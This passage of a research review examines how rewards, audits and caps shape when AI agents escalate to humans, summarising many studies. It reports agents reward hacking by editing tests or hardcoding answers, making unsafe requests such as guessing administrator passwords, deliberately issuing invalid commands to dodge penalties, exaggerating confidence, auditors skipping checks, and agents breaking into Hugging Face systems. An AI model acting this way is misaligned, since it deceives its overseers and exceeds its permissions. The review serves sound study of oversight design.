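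| Wang and colleagues | 0.5 if nothing is missing | 0.5 if something is missing | Whether information is missing, and correct answers | Slightly too much on complete problems |

Researchers can easily create tasks with known gaps by removing facts from complete ones, but a company has no record of what is missing from its real cases. Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's sampled answers disagree. That would miss cases in which the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

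Labels that describe the task also ignore the agent's ability. A strong agent may correctly infer something that a weak one has to ask about, but both would earn the same bonus for asking. PACT's labels depend on whether this robot would have been wrong without asking. A lucky guess then counts as needing no question, which is unfair in a single case but right on average, because the best decision depends on how often the robot errs.

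The shop could build similar labels by comparing the agent's decisions with a supervisor's on a sample of claims, including ones the agent would have handled itself. This takes review time during training, but nobody has to list every gap in every claim.

### Raising the price step by step

These experiments show that an agent can learn to ask for help even when its reward function penalizes some questions. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a company only deducts a point for each escalation, because the reward functions in these experiments also give the agent points specifically for useful or needed questions. In Trinh and colleagues' reward function, for example, a question that finds a gap earns at least 0.3 after the penalty.

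The most direct test, described earlier, would be to train the same agent under several escalation penalties and check which needed questions it stops asking. Ramrakhya and colleagues varied the number of free questions but kept the penalty at 0.05. Li and colleagues varied the size of their ambiguity bonus, but this changes both the reward for needed questions and the penalty for needless ones.

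*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) comes closest to such a test. It describes assistants that learn to maximise a reward defined by numerical costs given in their input, so one model can work with different costs without retraining. Li and colleagues cite results for this method on the financial questions, where the assistant asked about 42.9% of ambiguous requests and 20.6% of clear ones. A single pair of rates cannot show how many needed questions the assistant drops as the cost of asking rises, or whether it drops the least valuable ones first.

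## How agents use escalation in realistic tasks and in deployment

Companies rarely publish the rewards they use to train the agents they sell, so outsiders have to judge those agents by their behaviour. Two recent experiments gave trained models tasks they could not properly complete, then added a clearer way to ask for help. The models' training stayed the same, so a change in reward cannot explain any change in their behaviour.

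### Carrying on after the evidence is in

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took 102 repair tasks in Python software and altered the agent's working environment in twelve ways. Six are lasting barriers that only an outsider can remove, such as a source folder that the agent has no permission to change. Three prevent testing but still allow useful edits, and two clear up if the agent tries again. In the last condition, the reported bug is already gone. Eight models attempted the tasks, for a total of 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

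For each lasting barrier, the researchers specified what an agent must have seen to know that it needs help. For the locked folder, the agent must have had an edit refused and either seen who owns the files or tried and failed to change their permissions. A program then found the step at which each run met this standard. Chen and colleagues call an agent's failure to act on this evidence the "evidence-action gap".

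Each model attempted each task with basic tools and again with an extra tool that ended the run and sent a ticket to a human. The instructions were to use the extra tool for lasting problems the model could not fix. With only the basic tools, the agent could still end the run honestly by stopping, marking its work as unverified and explaining why. The table shows what happened at the lasting barriers once an agent had enough evidence.

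| | Basic tools | With escalation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Further tool calls, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs the agent ended within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that hit the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Agents had enough evidence to stop after about 7.5 steps on average in both settings, so the tool's benefit did not come from faster diagnosis. The unsafe requests included guessing administrator passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling tests. Every unsafe request detected at these barriers came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. At that point, an agent has almost no chance of completing the repair, so by the threshold formula it should hand the task over at nearly any sensible penalty for escalating.

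The effect varied greatly between models. For Kimi K2.5, the share of runs that hit the limit fell by 73 percentage points. The two GPT-5.6 models never hit it, even with the basic tools. Qwen3-Coder-30B filed a ticket in only 19.7% of blocked runs and usually declared its work complete but unverified instead.

For this last model, Chen and colleagues added a program that detected telling combinations of errors and reminded the model to review what it could still do. On 102 tasks from another benchmark, the reminder raised the share of blocked runs with an accepted escalation from 16.3% to 42.5%. When they also had the software remove the fault after each accepted escalation, the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks without faults hardly changed.

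The escalation tool also led to some over-escalation. On the two faults that clear up by themselves, GPT-5.6 Terra's repair success fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, or 13 fewer repairs in 204 attempts. In nine of the 204 attempts, it escalated without changing any code, although the environment would have worked again after two failed calls. These early escalations explain at most nine of the 13 lost repairs, and chance may explain some of the rest. Averaged over all eight models, success on these faults fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

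The nine failures would also have done less harm in deployment. The main experiment ended each run at the handover, but a human who received the ticket could have told the agent to try again. The principal would then have lost a few minutes of review time instead of the repair. How much this matters depends on how often real faults clear up by themselves, which can't be estimated from the benchmark because its designers chose the mix of faults.

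A ticket must also give the human enough information to act. GPT-5.6 Terra judged 3,149 tickets and rated 74.1% as sufficient and the rest as partly sufficient. Nearly all of them explained what was blocking the agent and what help it needed, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had already done or tested. Kimi filed tickets in 82% of blocked runs, but only 52.7% of its tickets were rated sufficient. GPT-5.6 Terra's own tickets received the highest rating, 92.1%. It was not shown which model had written each ticket, but its ratings may still have been biased towards its own style.

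### Reporting a broken test

Coding agents often work until their program passes a set of tests. If a test is faulty, a correct program may fail it, and the agent may then cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or editing the test file. Engineers call this reward hacking. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests. Some runs included a tool for reporting a problem to a human reviewer, some a written policy against cheating, and some both. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, with 360 runs for each combination.

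| | No reporting tool | Reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| **No policy** | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| **Policy** | 9.7% | 5.3% |

The tool cut cheating by 36% when there was no policy and by 45% when there was one. With both in place, six of the eight models never cheated. The other two were Gemini models, and one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated slightly more often when it had only the tool or only the policy.

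The agents did not achieve this by giving up, since they solved 50.6% of the problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both. Of their 154 reports, 153 named the real fault, and only two came from runs in which the agent also cheated.

Nine problems are a small sample, especially since the rate of cheating with neither measure ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another. Gomez left out models that cheated in fewer than 8% of runs during screening, and also used the screening rates as the baseline in the results, so chance may have made that baseline slightly too high.

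A bigger difficulty is that the prompt that came with the tool told the models that reporting a problem is always preferable to gaming the tests. When they also had the policy, the prompt added that escalating a task does not count as failing to complete it. Gomez acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tool from the effect of this wording. In further runs, a short instruction against cheating, with no tool or policy document, reduced the rate to 16.9%, close to the 15.0% for the tool and its prompt.

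An earlier test suggests that letting agents ask for human help can reduce cheating more than a strict instruction does. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives agents tests that contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by cheating. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) summarises the benchmark's results for GPT-5. On simple tasks, telling the model to stop and report such conflicts cut cheating from 92% to 1%. On tasks involving a whole software project, the same kind of instruction cut it only from 66% to 54%, while allowing the model to request human intervention cut it to 9%.

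Lack of ability does not seem to be the main cause of the cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, models were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task when the original was easy.

### How much a usable channel explains

Agents in both main experiments could have been honest without a new tool. In Gomez's runs, however, many noticed a problem and left it out of their submitted answer. A model that read the agents' visible reasoning and code comments found concern about the tests in 44% of all runs, but the agents mentioned a problem in their submitted answer in only 12%.

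The instructions help explain this. Gomez's basic prompt told the agent to keep going until its solution passed all the tests, so an agent that stopped early with an honest explanation would have disobeyed it. The reporting tool and its prompt made stopping an acceptable way to finish. Chen and colleagues' tool and instructions did the same for agents that were stuck.

A company whose agent under-escalates may therefore blame the reward when the agent has no usable way to escalate, or has instructions that treat stopping as failure. Adding an escalation tool and a few sentences of instructions costs much less than retraining a model. But these changes could work even if the problem has a different cause. Chen and colleagues suspect that agents persist because training rewards them for completing tasks, but they did not vary the training, so their results neither confirm nor refute this.

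One incident suggests that both explanations can apply at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test that included impossible tasks. According to Gomez, OpenAI's analysis lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the contributing problems. The analysis also found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during a training run, and that the training had reinforced this behaviour.

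An escalation channel also helps little if the model does not recognise when to use it. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely escalated until it received reminders, and the models in Trinh and colleagues' test asked too few questions even though they had a question tool throughout.

### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and is the largest published record of a deployed agent's questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but the agent's questions increased faster and outnumbered the interruptions.

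Another model sorted the reasons for these stops. The most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Requests for credentials or other access made up 12%, and requests for approval before an action made up 11%. These two kinds of request are the clearest cases of escalation, because the agent needs something that only a person with more authority can give.

Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of these interruptions may have provided information that the agent should have asked for, but the figures do not show how many.

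Anthropic points out that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Asking more on hard tasks is consistent with good judgement, since an agent is more likely to be wrong on them, but it does not show that the agent asks often enough. For example, an agent could ask only twice as often on tasks where it is ten times as likely to be wrong.

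Newer models show a similar pattern in simulated work, where researchers can check whether a question was useful. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On information-finding tasks, where users often leave out requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model asked in more than 5%.

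Many of the questions were poor. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 24% concerned a requirement that the user had left out, 53% concerned one that the user had already stated, and 23% concerned neither. On tasks that required an action, agents asked much more often when the user wanted to review the action first (78% of runs) than when the user wanted the agent to go ahead (16%).

Asking can also be a way to end the work early. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines one project in which a person and coding agents, including Claude Code, worked to make a program run faster. Claude Code asked the person 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to stop or accept the program as it was. The large improvements came after the person redirected the agent or rejected its claim that it had reached a limit, and none came after the person supplied missing information. This is a single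 project, but the agent's behavior resembles the earlier model of an agent that passes cases up without working on them.

Interruptions are as hard to interpret as questions. *SWE-chat* (2026) studied real users' sessions with coding agents and found that most sessions were largely successful. In the 50 lowest-rated sessions, one of the most common failures was that the user interrupted and left before the agent had delivered anything useful. An interruption may therefore mean the user corrected the agent, lost patience with it or changed plans.

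### Why observation cannot isolate the reward

None of these records shows how a reward affects escalation, because the developers have mostly not published the rewards. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, but its study does not give the reward for asking a question or the penalty for asking a needless one. Two models that ask at different rates may differ in their rewards, training examples, ability and developers' instructions. Their users may also give them different tasks.

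Comparing versions of one product over time has the same problem. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Interventions could have fallen because the model improved and needed less help, or because staff trusted it more, without any change in the reward for asking questions.

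In March 2026, the coding-software company Cursor published a rare account of how a reward affected a deployed agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes to a user's code, so a bad edit can lower its score.

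At one point, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The company wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward gave it no reason to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses containing edits fell, so the company changed the reward to stabilise that share.

This is what the threshold formula predicts when errors are penalized and escalation is not. The questions went to the user, as in most of the training experiments. Jackson and colleagues give no details of the new reward and did not run the old and new versions side by side, so this is a company's account of its own product, not a controlled experiment. It is still more direct evidence about reward than the usage figures, because the developers knew what they had been rewarding.

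They describe a second way Composer avoided a penalty. The company used to discard training examples that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. The company closed this loophole by counting these examples as failures. A support agent could similarly learn to escalate cases it is likely to fail if its developer leaves every escalated case out of the score.

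### What human oversight costs

Companies have a financial reason to limit escalation. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* is the source of the widely repeated figure that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable costs of running an AI agent for customer service in banking. Computing charges for the text the agent reads and writes typically make up only 20% to 25%. The variable costs exclude fixed expenses such as servers and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

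On these figures, halving the cost of oversight would cut variable costs by more than a third, while halving the computing charge would cut them by about an eighth at most. McKinsey expects experts to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs in a different banking task, opening accounts for new customers. If reviewers also checked 15% of the customer-service agent's runs, one review would cost about 20 times as much as the computing for an average run.

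McKinsey bases its article on its own analysis and its work with clients, and does not explain how it calculated the shares. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, repeats the figure as a McKinsey finding but adds no data. It argues that banks should place human checks according to the risk of each action.

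The figure is also a poor basis for an escalation charge. It combines cases the agent chose to escalate with reviews the bank would have done anyway, and a charge can reduce only the agent's escalations. It also leaves out the errors that reviewers prevent, so an agent that stopped escalating would seem to save money, as in the earlier example of recorded costs.

### Counting cases closed without a human

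*When 'Escalate to Human' Becomes the Queue*, an article for companies that run support agents, argues that agents judged by their containment rate, which many teams call the deflection rate, can end up escalating too much, even though in theory this metric suppresses escalation.

According to the article, a wrong answer leads to a complaint and a poor rating, and a clarifying question may annoy the customer, but a polite handover to a human ends the agent's part in the conversation without penalty. Retraining and changes to the agent's instructions therefore come to favour handing over doubtful cases, including ones the agent could have solved. The article describes a company whose human queue grew after it introduced an agent, but gives no figures from a real company.

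The argument has a gap, because the article defines the deflection rate as the share of enquiries the agent handles without passing them to a human, so an early handover lowers the score. Escalation carries no penalty only if the company counts some handovers as deflected, or if the rate never affects how the agent is trained or adjusted.

The threshold formula gives both predictions, depending on how the agent is scored. Suppose that 30% of the shop's customers demand a human after a wrong decision, and that the agent earns a point for every case that no human touches. Even a decision that is certain to be wrong earns 0.7 points on average, while escalating earns nothing, so the agent never escalates. If the agent instead earns no points and loses one whenever a customer demands a human, it loses 0.3 points on average for a wrong decision and none for escalating, so it escalates whenever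 it has any doubt.

No published data appear to show which effect is more common among support agents. Composer's questions show that an agent can learn to overuse an option that lets it avoid a task without penalty, but Composer writes code and its reward was not based on a deflection rate. Testing the two predictions would require published escalation rates from before and after a company changed how it scores its agent.

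A single rate also doesn't show what happens after a handover. The article compares a human who needs thirty seconds to approve a well-prepared refund with one who spends twenty minutes sorting out a confused conversation. Both count as one escalation, although the second takes forty times as long. The article recommends reporting four outcomes separately: cases the agent closed with a sign that the customer was satisfied, cases it closed without one, handovers a human resolved quickly, and handovers a human resolved slowly. Suppressed escalation could then show up as an increase in cases closed without a sign of satisfaction. Quick handovers are harder to interpret, because the agent may have prepared the case well or the case may never have needed a human.

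The article proposes a further check to identify needless handovers. It counts an escalation as necessary if the human did something the agent had no permission to do or used information the agent could not reach, and as avoidable otherwise. This definition leaves out uncertainty. If the shop's agent could read the same warehouse records as the supervisor, escalating the lamp claim would count as avoidable, even though the agent is only 90% sure and escalating saves the shop $5 on average.

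## Reward designs that keep costs down without suppressing escalation

Charging the agent the review cost for each escalation works if the principal finds every error, the agent knows its own chance of being right, and the reviewer reads every case. The designs below are for when one of these conditions fails. To compare them, this section uses the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, in which a review costs 1 and an error costs 4. The best policy in that example escalates the 500 decisions where the agent's chance of being right is below 0.75. It costs the principal 750, while escalating everything or nothing costs 1,000.

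### Random audits

If nobody would normally discover the agent's errors, an agent that loses 1 for each escalation never escalates. To prevent this, the principal can check a random 10% of the actions the agent takes alone and deduct 40 for each error found. The average penalty for a wrong action is then 0.1 × 40 = 4, so the agent's threshold returns to 0.75. The agent acts alone on 500 cases, and the principal audits 50 of them. If an audit costs as much as a review, the total cost rises from 750 to 800. The audits find about six errors, and if the principal can still reverse them, it recovers about 25.

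Audits are worth their cost only when many errors would otherwise go undetected. If complaints and accounts already reveal 80% of errors, the uncorrected agent costs 766, and audits costing 50 would cost more than they save. Raising the error charge from 4 to 5 would restore the threshold at no cost, but the principal must know the detection rate to set that charge. The principal can estimate the rate with a single round of audits, by comparing the errors found in a sample with those already on record.

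Such a sample need not be large. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that 200 human checks estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on a broad knowledge test to within about 2.5 percentage points. Each of the model's confidence levels received checks in proportion to its number of answers. A simple random sample of 200 would typically be off by 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence helped only a little. Giving every confidence level the same number of checks was worse, with a typical error of 4.6 points.

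The charge of 40 should apply only to errors that the audits find. If complaints reveal half of all errors and the principal charges 40 for those too, the expected charge for an error rises to 22. The agent then escalates about 900 cases, and the total cost, excluding audits, is 917.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies when a closer inspection is worth its price. A principal buys work from an AI provider that could secretly use a cheaper model. The principal sees a rough signal of quality for free and can then pay for an inspection that gives a better one. In one example, good work is worth 2 and costs the provider 1. The free signal reveals nothing and an inspection costs 1, so inspecting the work uses up the whole gain.

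They also calculated the best contracts for real benchmark data. For general questions, the free signal was the length of the answer, and the inspection compared the answer with one from a reference model. Under the best contract, the buyer inspects only short answers, paying $0.47 for a short answer that wins the comparison and $0.03 for any long one. This leaves the buyer 14% better off than the best contract without selective inspection. For software repairs, the free signal was the result of two tests. When further tests are cheap, the buyer does best to run them on code that passed both. When they cost more, it is better to run them on code that failed both, and when they cost more still, to run none. No provider or model responded to these contracts, so the results only show what a rational provider would do.

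The shop could use free signals in the same way and audit large claims more often than small ones. It would then have to charge less for each error found on a large claim than on a small one. If either kind of error costs the shop 4, and it audits 20% of large claims and 5% of small ones, it should charge 20 for an error found on a large claim and 80 for one found on a small claim.

### Rare audits with large charges

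In theory, the principal can bring the cost of audits close to zero by auditing less often and deducting more for each error found. Checking 1% of actions and deducting 400 per error also gives a threshold of 0.75, and the audits cost only 5. Saig and colleagues prove that a contract with random inspections generally has no optimal version, because the buyer can always save a little more by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment after an inspection. One of their remedies is to forbid paying more after an inspection than without one. Limiting the deduction has a similar effect here. If training can tolerate a deduction of at most 40, the principal must audit at least 10% of actions to keep the same threshold.

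Noise is a good reason for such a limit. When the agent is 70% sure, it loses 1.2 in reward on average by acting alone and 1 by escalating. For training to measure the average loss from acting with a standard error of 0.1, half the difference between the two options, it needs about 340 attempts if the principal finds every error, 4,700 with 10% audits and 48,000 with 1% audits. Dividing all the deductions by ten would make the largest one smaller, but would shrink the difference between acting and escalating by the same factor.

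Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, measured this effect in simulated payments to groups of six agents. The variance of the payments was 15 times as high with 10% audits as with full auditing on a web-search task, and 30 times as high on a database task. At the 10% rate, the principal audited nobody in more than half of the rounds.

Training with GRPO could make this design fail, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives a lone penalized attempt the same value whatever the size of the penalty. A penalty of 40 for an error found in an audit would then have no more weight than a penalty of 1 for escalating. Since audits find only one error in ten, the agent could learn to stop escalating. Developers who use rare, large penalties should leave out the division.

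### Keeping the auditor honest

An agent that can predict audits will be careful only when it expects one. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure to prevent this. One model answers, a second model flags answers it thinks are wrong, and a judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the others. The random draw happens after the answer and the decision whether to flag it are final, and neither model sees the draw. The paper also warns against recording an unreviewed answer as correct, but it does not test the procedure.

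They trained one model to write programs and another, the auditor, to expose bugs in them. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor found fewer bugs as the writer improved, and at one point in training it declined to check 99.7% of the time. Auditing can also fall in their theoretical model. When neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards, so a heavier penalty for the writer only reduces auditing.

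In another run, a program switched between eight sets of rewards during training. The share of problems with a wrong solution fell from 62% to 29%, compared with about 60% under fixed rewards. The writer also declined many more problems, and on a new set of problems it solved fewer than a model trained under one of the fixed rewards. Each method had only one training run.

A human auditor of the 500 kept cases would find an error in one case out of eight, and could be tempted to stop looking too. The shop can test this by adding claims with known errors to the audits. If the auditor catches only half of those errors, the real detection rate is 5% and the charge should be 80. An agent could also exploit a careless auditor by making its errors look convincing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only their outputs,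 so an auditor should check the warehouse records as well as the agent's explanation.

### Waiving the charge when the reviewer disagrees

Under another design, the agent sends the reviewer a proposed decision with each escalation, and the principal waives the escalation charge if the reviewer changes it. If the agent's proposal is right with probability p and the charge is k, escalating costs p × k on average. With every error found, acting alone costs (1 − p) × 4, so the agent escalates when

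p < 4 / (4 + k).

A charge of 1 gives a threshold of 0.80, which is slightly too high and costs 760. A charge of 4/3 restores the threshold to 0.75. The table compares this rule with an ordinary charge.

| Charge | Errors found | Total with ordinary charge | Total with waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 750 | 760 |
| 4/3 | 100% | 778 | 750 |
| 2 | 100% | 1,000 | 778 |
| 1 | 50% | 1,000 | 778 |
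| 4/3 | 50% | 1,000 | 840 |

The waiver makes mistakes in setting the charge much less harmful. An agent that is nearly certain to be wrong expects almost no charge for escalating, so it still escalates even when the principal misses half of its errors. To apply the rule, the principal needs only the agent's proposal and the reviewer's decision.

However, the agent can avoid the charge by making a bad proposal. Suppose it is 90% sure that the shop should pay a claim. It expects to lose 0.9 of the charge if it proposes paying, but only 0.1 if it proposes refusing. With a charge of 1 or 4/3, an agent that learns this does better by escalating every case, and the total returns to 1,000. Asking for the proposal before the agent decides whether to escalate does not help if the same reward trains both steps. The principal could instead, as in Overman and Bayati's game, have a model with fixed parameters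 make the proposal and a separate policy decide whether to ask, so that the policy cannot weaken the proposal.

The waiver also rewards an agent for skipping its share of the work. In the earlier example, the agent had a 60% chance of being right at first sight, and it lost 0.7 by working on the case before acting alone. With a waivable charge of 1, it loses only 0.6 by escalating without working on the case, so it does no work. Raising the charge to 4/3 increases that loss to 0.8, which makes working on the case the better choice again.

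Reviewers can also undermine the rule. If they approve proposals without reading them, the agent never gets a waiver, and a charge of 4/3 lowers its threshold to 0.67. If they earn credit for each correction, they have a reason to change sound proposals, and the agent is then charged for fewer escalations. The shop should therefore have someone else independently decide a sample of the escalated claims.

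*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on a machine. The robot explores tunnels and can ask a remote operator for directions. It earns 1 point for each step on which it explores new ground and loses 1 otherwise. It earns between 6 and 11 points if the operator's help leads to progress and loses 1 if it doesn't. When a request goes unanswered, the robot loses 1 point if it then makes progress alone and earns 1 if it stays stuck.

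This reward is far more generous than a waiver. If we ignore later steps, a robot that is certain to make progress alone still gains by asking whenever help has more than a 29% chance of working. It could also gain by getting stuck on purpose. Nevertheless, Jiang and colleagues report fewer unnecessary requests and more progress per request than with a fixed rule that calls for help when the robot slows down. The robot learned from recordings of 134 missions, so it had little opportunity to discover tricks that weren't in them. Jiang and colleagues did not compare this reward with a fixed penalty for asking. Trinh and colleagues also rewarded useful questions, and their coding agents learned to ask better ones.

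### A budget of escalations

The principal can also make escalation free up to a cap and charge the agent only for errors. The agent then escalates the cases where it expects the largest error charge. A cap of 500 gives the lowest total cost, 750, compared with 790 for caps of 300 and 700.

This design does not require the principal to know the detection rate. If the principal finds half of all errors, the expected charge for each error is halved, but the same 500 cases are still the riskiest for the agent. This no longer holds when some kinds of error are easier to find than others. Suppose the principal finds every error on half of the cases and a quarter of the errors on the other half. The agent then escalates 400 cases from the first half and 100 from the second, and the total rises to 840.

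The principal needs to know how many hard cases will arrive. The table shows how results change with this number. The agent's chances range from 0.5 to 0.75 on a hard day and from 0.75 to 1 on an easy day. In the last column, the agent can escalate 300 cases without penalty and receives a penalty of 1 for each one after that.

| | Charge of 1 each | Cap of 500 | 300 free, then 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
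| Ordinary day | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Hard day | 1,000 | 1,125 | 1,000 |
| Easy day | 500 | 625 | 545 |
| Ordinary day, half of errors found | 1,000 | 750 | 790 |

A strict cap fails on a bad day, when a faulty delivery produces hundreds of doubtful claims and the agent has to guess at half of them. It also wastes reviews on an easy day, because an agent with free escalations left has no reason to save them. Charging only beyond the cap works almost as well as the better of the other two designs in every row. The free allowance also gives an agent in training some reason to keep escalating, which could help prevent policy collapse. Ramrakhya and colleagues tested such an allowance on their household robot, though its questions went to the user.

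Training has to score the whole batch of cases together. If it scores each case separately, a free escalation always looks better than risking an error charge, so the agent escalates the first 500 cases whatever they are and decides the rest alone, which brings the total to 1,000.

A longer budget period, such as a month, would let the agent save escalations from easy days for hard ones, but the agent would have to predict how many it will need later. If it saves 200 of its 500 escalations for an emergency that never happens, the total is again 790. *BAGEN* (2026) treats a similar task, estimating how much money or computing an agent still needs to finish its work, as a separate skill from judging whether an answer is right. An agent could therefore be well calibrated on each claim and still manage its budget badly.

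A design can also cap errors instead of escalations. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) tests a system in which several models discuss a question and act only if the estimated risk of a wrong action is below a limit. With a limit of 10%, the system deferred on every question. With a limit of 30%, it acted on 64% of the questions in one knowledge test, and its rate of wrong actions was 3.1%. The rate stayed within the limit in every test, but it was so far below the limit that the system deferred many questions it could probably have answered.

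### Reviewers with too much to read

A cap is most useful when reviewers are overloaded. Suppose the reviewer can read 400 cases carefully and approves any others unread. An agent with a threshold of 0.75 sends 500 cases, so the reviewer approves 100 unread and misses about 38 errors. Even if the unread approvals add no review cost, the total cost is 800. A cap of 400 lowers it to 760.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this problem with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A separate program scored each action's risk and decided which to send to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer was reliable for a set number of cases, then got steadily worse. When that number was 25, escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 64% of actions, the best rate, let 42% through. This result follows from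 the assumed pattern of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people.

A charge that rises with the length of the queue could serve the same purpose as a cap. If the charge for a review is 1 in a quiet hour and 1.6 in a busy one, the best threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.60. The company would have to tell the agent the current charge and train it to respond. The models that were given the stakes in a prompt mostly failed to respond to them. Software that applies the threshold for the agent avoids this difficulty.

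### Sharing the outcome of escalated cases

An agent can also share responsibility for the reviewer's decisions, losing 4 for every wrong outcome, whoever made the decision, and 1 for every review. It then chooses the best escalation threshold for the reviewer it has. The total loss is 750 with a perfect reviewer and 910 with one who is right 90% of the time.

To apply this rule, the principal has to find out whether the reviewer was right. If it counts every reviewed case as correct, the agent ignores the less accurate reviewer's mistakes and the total rises from 910 to 950. Letting reviewers grade their own decisions would cause the same problem. The agent could also steer the reviewer towards decisions whose errors are rarely discovered, such as refusing a customer who then leaves. Audits should therefore include escalated cases.

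This design rewards an agent for helping the reviewer decide correctly. If a clear summary raises the reviewer's accuracy from 90% to 95%, the agent loses 0.2 less per escalation. Penalizing the agent for the reviewer's time, as suggested earlier, gives it another reason to write a clear summary.

Overman and Bayati trained agents with a shared reward of this kind, and the agents learned to ask at nearly every risky step. In another version of their gridworld experiment, the agent and the simulated human had different private costs for asking and overseeing, and unsafe moves still fell to zero. However, the designers knew where the danger was. In the office and household tasks, every risky step was labelled with the probability and severity of harm, which a company would have to estimate from its own records.

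### Letting the principal set the threshold

In the designs so far, the agent decides whether to escalate. It could instead report its chance of being right, and the principal's software could escalate every case below 0.75. If the reports are accurate, the total is 750.

This arrangement works well when the agent is overconfident. If the agent overestimates its chances by 0.1, the principal applies a threshold of 0.85 to its reports and restores the total to 750. If it is overconfident only about refunds, the principal raises only that threshold. The principal gets less information from an agent that makes its own decisions. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who has to infer an agent's mistaken beliefs from how it responds to a series of payment offers. When the agent reports probabilities, the principal can compare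 them directly with the outcomes.

This is risky because the agent's report now determines who handles the case. Zhou and colleagues show that a proper scoring rule, which normally makes honest reports best, fails near a cutoff if the agent gains anything by being on one side of it. Suppose the agent is penalized by the squared-error score described earlier but earns 0.01 for every case it decides itself. Overstating its chance by d adds d² to its average penalty, so the agent benefits from any overstatement of less than 0.1 that reaches the cutoff. It reports 0.75 whenever its true chance is between 0.65 and 0.75, and the total rises to 790. Giving the score 25 times as much weight reduces the largest worthwhile overstatement to 0.02 and the total to about 752.

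Language models showed the same behaviour. Six agents each reported their confidence in the material they had found, and a coordinator used the material from the two most confident. When the prompt rewarded selection, reported confidence rose by 22 percentage points, and 96% of the agents that could cross the selection cutoff by exaggerating did so. Adding a proper scoring rule reduced the rise to 7 points, but 52% still crossed the cutoff. These models had only read about the rewards, not trained under them.

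Subtracting the benefit of selection from the agent's payment worked much better. In a test where the agents could look up the expected payment for each possible report, exaggeration across the cutoff fell from 75% with the scoring rule alone to about 2%. But the estimate of the benefit has to be accurate. In a simulation where it was off by 5%, only about 15% of selections matched those made under honest reports. With a more elaborate rule that also charged each agent for displacing a better one, 46.5% matched.

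The simplest way to avoid rewarding an agent for keeping cases it should escalate is to give it no points for deciding a case itself. In training, the agent should report a probability for every case and earn the same score whether it or a human would have handled the case, as in Che and colleagues' method for abstention.

### Decisions that always go to a human

Some decisions should not depend on the agent's reward at all. Penalties require someone to find errors and put a value on them, and people can't agree on a value for some harms, such as destroying a customer's only copy of a document.

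The principal can often justify a mandatory review without knowing exactly how much the harm would cost. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 decisions could cause such harm, and that the agent's chances of deciding them correctly range from 0.5 to 1 as usual. With a threshold of 0.75, the agent would decide ten of them alone and make 1.25 errors on average. Reviewing those ten costs 10, so mandatory review is worthwhile if an error costs more than 8, only twice the normal amount.

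Raising the error charge for these decisions would protect less well. If an error costs 10,000 times as much as a review, the agent should act without escalating only when it is at least 99.99% confident. To be 95% confident that the agent is wrong less than once in 10,000 cases, the principal would need to see about 30,000 cases in a row without an error. Until then, the principal cannot tell whether a reported confidence of 99.99% is accurate.

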